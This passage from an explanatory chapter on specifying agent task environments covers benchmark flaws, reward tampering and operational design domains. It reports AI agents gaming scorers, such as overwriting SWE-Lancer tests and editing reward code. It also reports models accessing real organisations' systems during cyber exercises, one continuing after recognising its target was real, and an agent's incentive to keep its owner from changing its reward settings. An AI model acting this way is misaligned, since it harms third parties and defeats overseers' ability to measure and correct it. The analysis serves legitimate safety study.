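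By this measure, a task can also be easier than its delayed rewards suggest. In the earlier example of switching to a higher income, value iteration with $\gamma = 0.9$ needed a look-ahead of three steps to prefer the switch. But an agent that tries each option once and then acts at random earns 18 by switching and at most 17.2 by collecting first. Because random behaviour soon makes the switch, a look-ahead of one step is enough to choose correctly.

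Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks. It matched the performance of two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, more closely than earlier theoretical measures did. Later work extended the idea to stochastic environments.

No column in the textbook's table provides this information. The two locks differ only in when the rewards arrive. The measure doesn't transfer directly to language-model agents, because they start from what they learned in earlier training rather than from random actions. If that training makes sensible continuations likely, the agent needs fewer tries to identify the best action. The same environment could therefore have a short effective horizon for one model and a long one for another.

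### Why benchmark comparisons can mislead

Most benchmarks differ in several ways at once. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) tabulates 24 kinds of task for language-model agents. In 16, the goal is to bring about some state of the world, and the agent can always change the world. In the other eight, the goal is to answer a question, and the agent can change the world in only one. Most of these eight are scored by comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer, but none of the 16 is. If agents scored higher on the question-answering tasks, it could be because their actions had no lasting effects or because the scoring was different. Luo and colleagues complain that researchers often choose environments for their popularity, which makes it even harder to tell which properties matter.

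Even the number of steps, which seems easy to measure, can mislead us about why a task is difficult. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tests eight models on 120 tasks from six families, measuring a task's length by the number of actions in a reference solution. It compares tasks only within the same family, and finds that models completed the longer ones less often. The paper describes this only as an association, since longer tasks may be harder for other reasons.

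The length of the agent's own run is a worse measure. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones when the comparison mixed easy and hard tasks, but shorter when it was between runs on the same task. Hard tasks produce long runs, but so do capable agents that keep working where others give up. A designer who saw only the mixed figures might make agents stop sooner and so perform worse.

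The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change one thing, such as stopping the clock in Gaia2's timed tasks. An experiment in the phone-support benchmark nearly did this by giving the customer some of the tools, but that also changed what the agent knew. Such experiments show that the properties of a task environment can have large effects. But the software around the model can matter as much, as it did when one model played ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses.

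Results also date quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a year-old result describes models with about a seventh of the current horizon. The weaknesses of one generation also don't always persist in the next. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues listed "symbolic regression", in which the agent must work out a hidden function and each probe carries a penalty, among the hardest tasks for their length. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one task from that family, but METR recorded an 83% success rate for its successor, Opus 4.6.

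## What goes wrong when the specification does not match the deployment?

A benchmark score measures performance in the task environment that the testers built, which may not be the one they intended. Similarly, a specification can differ from the deployed system in any of the four parts of PEAS.

### Performance measure

*Intelligent Agents* warns that a vacuum agent rewarded for collecting dirt can dump its load and clean it up again. Suppose both squares in the two-square world start dirty, and the agent earns 1 point each time it removes a square's dirt but can also dump dirt. An agent that only cleans earns 2 points in total, while one that alternates between sucking and dumping on square A earns 500 in 1,000 steps. The alternating agent would also earn 500 under the earlier measure, which counts clean squares, but the simple reflex agent would earn 1,998.

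The 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents* explains that a designer might still pick the worse measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. Benchmark developers face the same temptation, since running a few tests takes less work than finding out whether software really works.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist based on two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the scorer reports a success if and only if the agent has succeeded. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

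One of them was τ-bench, the predecessor of the phone-support benchmark described earlier. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow to be changed, and the right response is to leave the database as it was. These make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. In another 2%, the scorer only checks whether the reply contains a certain piece of text, so an agent that prints the whole database also passes those.

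Scorers can also reject correct answers. OpenAI reported audits of two software repair benchmarks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Neither audit examined a random sample, so the results are easy to misread.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
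| Tasks examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Why these tasks | The model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automated filter flagged them |
| Broken tasks found | 59.4% of the 138, or 82 | 200 by AI agents with a researcher's review, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

In one broken task from SWE-bench Verified, the hidden tests require a function name that the problem description never mentions. In another, the tests cover three faults, but the description mentions only one. If the 82 broken tasks were impossible to pass and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one it recalled details from the project's release notes. Three leading models could reproduce parts of some original solutions,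 which were evidently in their training data.

The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it provides little evidence about the opposite error, tests that accept wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found such tests in 5.2% of the set.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The best model score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model therefore passed about 587 tasks, but by the lower count of broken tasks only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these have tests that are too lax. In others, the model presumably guessed or remembered a requirement that the description leaves out. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That range excludes tasks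 that are too easy to pass, so it is compatible with OpenAI's figures. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Environment

A description of the environment can become false because the environment changes. The original OSWorld benchmark of computer use relied on live websites for some tasks. When Zhu and colleagues checked, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, and a leading open-source agent's score on that section was 28 percentage points too low.

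The environment class can also be too narrow. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics cards, and the programs are tested on random data. The values in the data varied, but its shape and memory layout did not, so programs that would have failed on other shapes passed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points.

These errors affected only scores, but in a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026, a false assumption about the environment did harm outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was reachable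 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

The false assumption was that everything the model could reach belonged to the exercise. A tester can reset a sealed simulation, but not other people's computers. The specification was also incomplete because the prompt set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

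The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real but continued, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it wasn't. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

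A confident false statement in the prompt can greatly distort an agent's judgement. Suppose the prompt leaves the agent 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and it then sees evidence that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the target is real rises only to about 1%. Realistic exercises make this worse, because convincing details are then almost as likely in a simulation as on the real internet. But if breaking into a real company is a thousand times as bad as finding the text is good, a 1% chance is still ample reason to stop. The models' actions were therefore not fully justified, although the prompt may explain their beliefs.

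Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and contrasts them with the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation. This description fits the start of each incident better than it fits Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. The company cautions against comparing the models from three uncontrolled incidents, and was arranging an outside review by METR.

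### Actuators and sensors

A short list of actuators can still allow almost anything, because a single item such as a command line lets an agent run any program on the computer. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes agents that have only the tools their task requires from general-purpose agents that can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

SWE-Lancer, another benchmark that Zhu and colleagues examined, was meant to test whether agents could add features to software. The designers intended agents to edit only the software, but agents could run Python scripts with full access to the file system, which also held the benchmark's tests. A password kept agents from reading the archive that contained the tests, but not from overwriting it. An agent could therefore replace the tests with ones that always passed and score 100% without adding any features.

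The list on paper can also differ from the permissions in the system. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, give the example of an agent whose policy allows it only to read data but whose login also allows it to write. They add that agents may be able to do together what none of them can do alone. If one agent retrieves account data, another prepares a payment and another submits it, the group can move money. A check of each agent's permissions might miss this.

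An agent's sensors can give it more information than the designer intended. An early version of KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics card's memory, where the agent's program could read them.

Outsiders may also control what the sensors deliver. A software agent's percepts include files and web pages that other people write. A seller could add a line to a product description telling AI shoppers to ignore cheaper offers. Because a language model receives its user's instructions and the seller's text as one stream of words, it may follow both. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

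If a designer estimates the formal model's observation probabilities from ordinary web pages, the estimates will be wrong once someone writes pages to exploit the agent. The average failure rate is then a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. Such an attacker makes the environment multi-agent by the textbook's test, even if the designer pictured a single program reading documents.

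A PEAS description lists the agent's sensors but not who can influence their input. A designer who also considers this can restrict the actuators, for example by letting the shopping agent read any page but requiring the user's approval before it pays.

### When the scorer is part of the environment

The 1995 chapter describes the performance measure as something outside observers apply to the agent, and PEAS lists it separately from the environment. In a running system, however, a program computes, stores and sends the score. An agent with the right actuators can change any of these steps, as the SWE-Lancer case shows.

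Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), analysed when an agent has a reason to do this. They treat the settings of the scoring rule as something that can change along with the rest of the world. If $S_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $\Theta_k$ the settings at that step, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise

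$$\sum_{k} R(S_k;\, \Theta_k).$$

It can raise this total by improving the state or by changing the settings.

Give the two-square vacuum world a dial that sets the points for each clean square. The dial starts at 1, and the agent can spend one step turning it to 10. With both squares dirty at the start, the totals over 1,000 steps are:

| What the agent does | Total as the dial counts it | Total at 1 point per clean square |
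|---|---|---|
| Cleans at once | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Turns the dial, then cleans | 19,960 | 1,996 |

Here the tampering delays cleaning by only one step. If the dial could also be set to reward dirt at a high enough rate, the agent would not clean the floor.

Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is to have the agent judge every future state by the settings in force when it makes its plan. At time $t$ it maximises $\sum_{k \ge t} R(S_k; \Theta_t)$, so the right-hand column applies and turning the dial loses 2 points.

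This creates a new problem when the owner wants to change the settings. Suppose she decides to reward quiet instead of cleanliness. If the agent foresees that it will stop cleaning after the change, it expects a worse result by its current settings, so it has a reason to keep her away from the dial. A variant of the remedy avoids this by having the agent plan as if it would follow its current settings forever. The agent then has no reason to turn the dial or guard it, though it may also start jobs that it will later abandon. Another approach is to have the agent treat the settings only as evidence of what the owner wants. The agent then gains nothing by turning the dial itself, because a setting it chose is not evidence of her wishes.

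An agent can also corrupt the information that goes into the rule without changing the rule itself. A vacuum agent could tape over its dirt sensor so that it always reports a clean floor. The proposed remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the floor, given everything it has observed and done. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a square is clean. A working sensor that is right 90% of the time raises this to 90% when it reports "clean". A taped sensor reports "clean" whether or not the square is clean, so the belief stays at 50% and the agent gets no extra reward for taping it.

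This remedy is in tension with Russell and Norvig's rule against letting an agent judge its own performance. It works only if the agent's model of the world is accurate and the agent can't alter the code that updates its beliefs, which is also part of the environment. The analysis applies to agents that plan by maximising a stated objective. When training adjusts a language model according to whatever score comes out, it will reinforce a model that happens to find a way to alter the score, whether or not the model planned to.

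There is some evidence that models can come to target the scoring process itself. In 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues, a language model learned a series of milder ways of gaming its tasks, then sometimes edited the code that computed its reward, which it had not been trained to do. It did this in well under 1% of trials, in an artificial setting. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked. This suggests that present agents may take an interest in the scorer even when nobody has designed the environment to encourage it.

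The practical response is to put the scorer where the agent can't reach it. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results, a separate evaluation agent computes each score on data that the working agent never sees, using a standard scoring program rather than the working agent's code. An auditing agent then reads the record of every run for signs of gaming, and the developers compared its verdicts with human judgements. They added these measures after trial runs exposed shortcuts. To separate the scorer in this way, the designer has to include it when specifying the environment and then check which actuators can reach it.

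### Specifying where a system may operate

Safety engineers address some of these problems for automated vehicles by writing down an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work. These include road types, speed, weather and time of day. Russell and Norvig's taxi, which might serve only Southern California, has a simple domain of this kind.

Unlike the environment entry in PEAS, the domain comes with a rule for what happens at its boundary. In the standard scale of driving automation, a level 3 vehicle drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 vehicle doesn't need a driver to intervene within its domain, so it must reach a safe stop by itself if conditions change. Only a level 5 vehicle has an unlimited domain.

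The rule works only if the vehicle can detect that it is leaving its domain early enough to respond. If the vehicle takes two minutes to find a safe place to stop, it must start looking at least two minutes before the snow becomes too deep for it.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, and observes that existing versions mostly list features of roads and weather. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, defines the domain as a certified subset of all possible states of the world,

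$$\mathcal{W}_{\text{ODD}} \subseteq \mathcal{W},$$

and holds that every safety guarantee lapses outside it. The subset depends on permission as well as ability. For example, a robot may be able to move through a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital's rules forbid it. The paper checks five aspects of the domain separately, including physical layout, visibility and access rules, while accepting that they may interact. That could be a weakness, since a robot might cope with a crowd and with dim light but not with both.

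Hsu and colleagues' proposal for financial firms is the most detailed. A firm would state the level of autonomy, domain, types of action and controls under which an agent works reliably. The claim no longer holds if the agent operates outside any of these conditions. The agent itself should recognise a request outside its domain and halt, refuse or pass it to a person. For example, a market research agent should refuse to help demand extra collateral from a client.

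The profile can be compared with PEAS as follows, though the pairing is an inference.

| PEAS | Counterpart in the profile |
|---|---|
| Performance measure | Pass-or-fail conditions that a good average can't offset |
| Environment | Use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure |
| Actuators | Separate lists of permitted and prohibited actions, graded by how reversible they are |
| Sensors | No separate entry; reading data counts as an action |
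| No counterpart | Who or what takes over when the agent can't continue; the controls around it; an expiry date; changes that void the claim |

The last row deals with several of the failures above. A new model, a new tool or a login with wider access can void the profile, even if it was accurate when written. The evidence also has to come from behaviour. If a person is supposed to approve every important action but the logs show instant approval of everything, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as working without step-by-step approval. They suggest testing reviewers by occasionally inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether anyone catches them.

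The proposal is a working draft from September 2026 and reports no trials. Its hardest requirement is probably detecting boundaries. A vehicle can measure snow, but whether a customer's message falls outside an agent's domain depends on what the message means. A customer can also word a forbidden request to resemble a permitted one.

### Grading agents by their environment

Some governance schemes use the environment to decide how much oversight an agent needs. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) includes the complexity of the environment among the factors that make a system more "agentic", along with the complexity of its goals, its adaptability and how independently it acts. According to Enterprise AI World's *AI Governance in the Age of Agentic AI*, Singapore's framework bases an agent's risk on its autonomy and on the tools and systems it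 can access.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is.

| Environment | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
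| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, as when a program suggests a diagnosis and a doctor acts on it. The same model can have different grades in different deployments, so a regulator could set stricter requirements for a program that controls medical equipment than for one that plays a game.

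However, the three kinds of environment (simulated, mediated by people, and physical) don't cover every case. A program that transfers money or deletes a company's records acts directly and may do permanent damage, but it fits none of them. The grades of zero for agents that only observe are also questionable. Hsu and colleagues point out that access to sensitive data can make even a read-only agent much riskier. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grades as rough guidance and suggest that considering speed, scale and reversibility might improve them.

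Such a grade also depends on somebody describing the environment correctly. The models in Anthropic's exercises were meant to act in a simulated environment, which would have put them in the simulated row, at E.3 or below, but they were acting on other organisations' computers. A description of the exercises would not have revealed this. To address the problem, Hsu and colleagues distinguish between a profile that a firm compiles from its own documents and one for which it has tested what the deployed agent can do.
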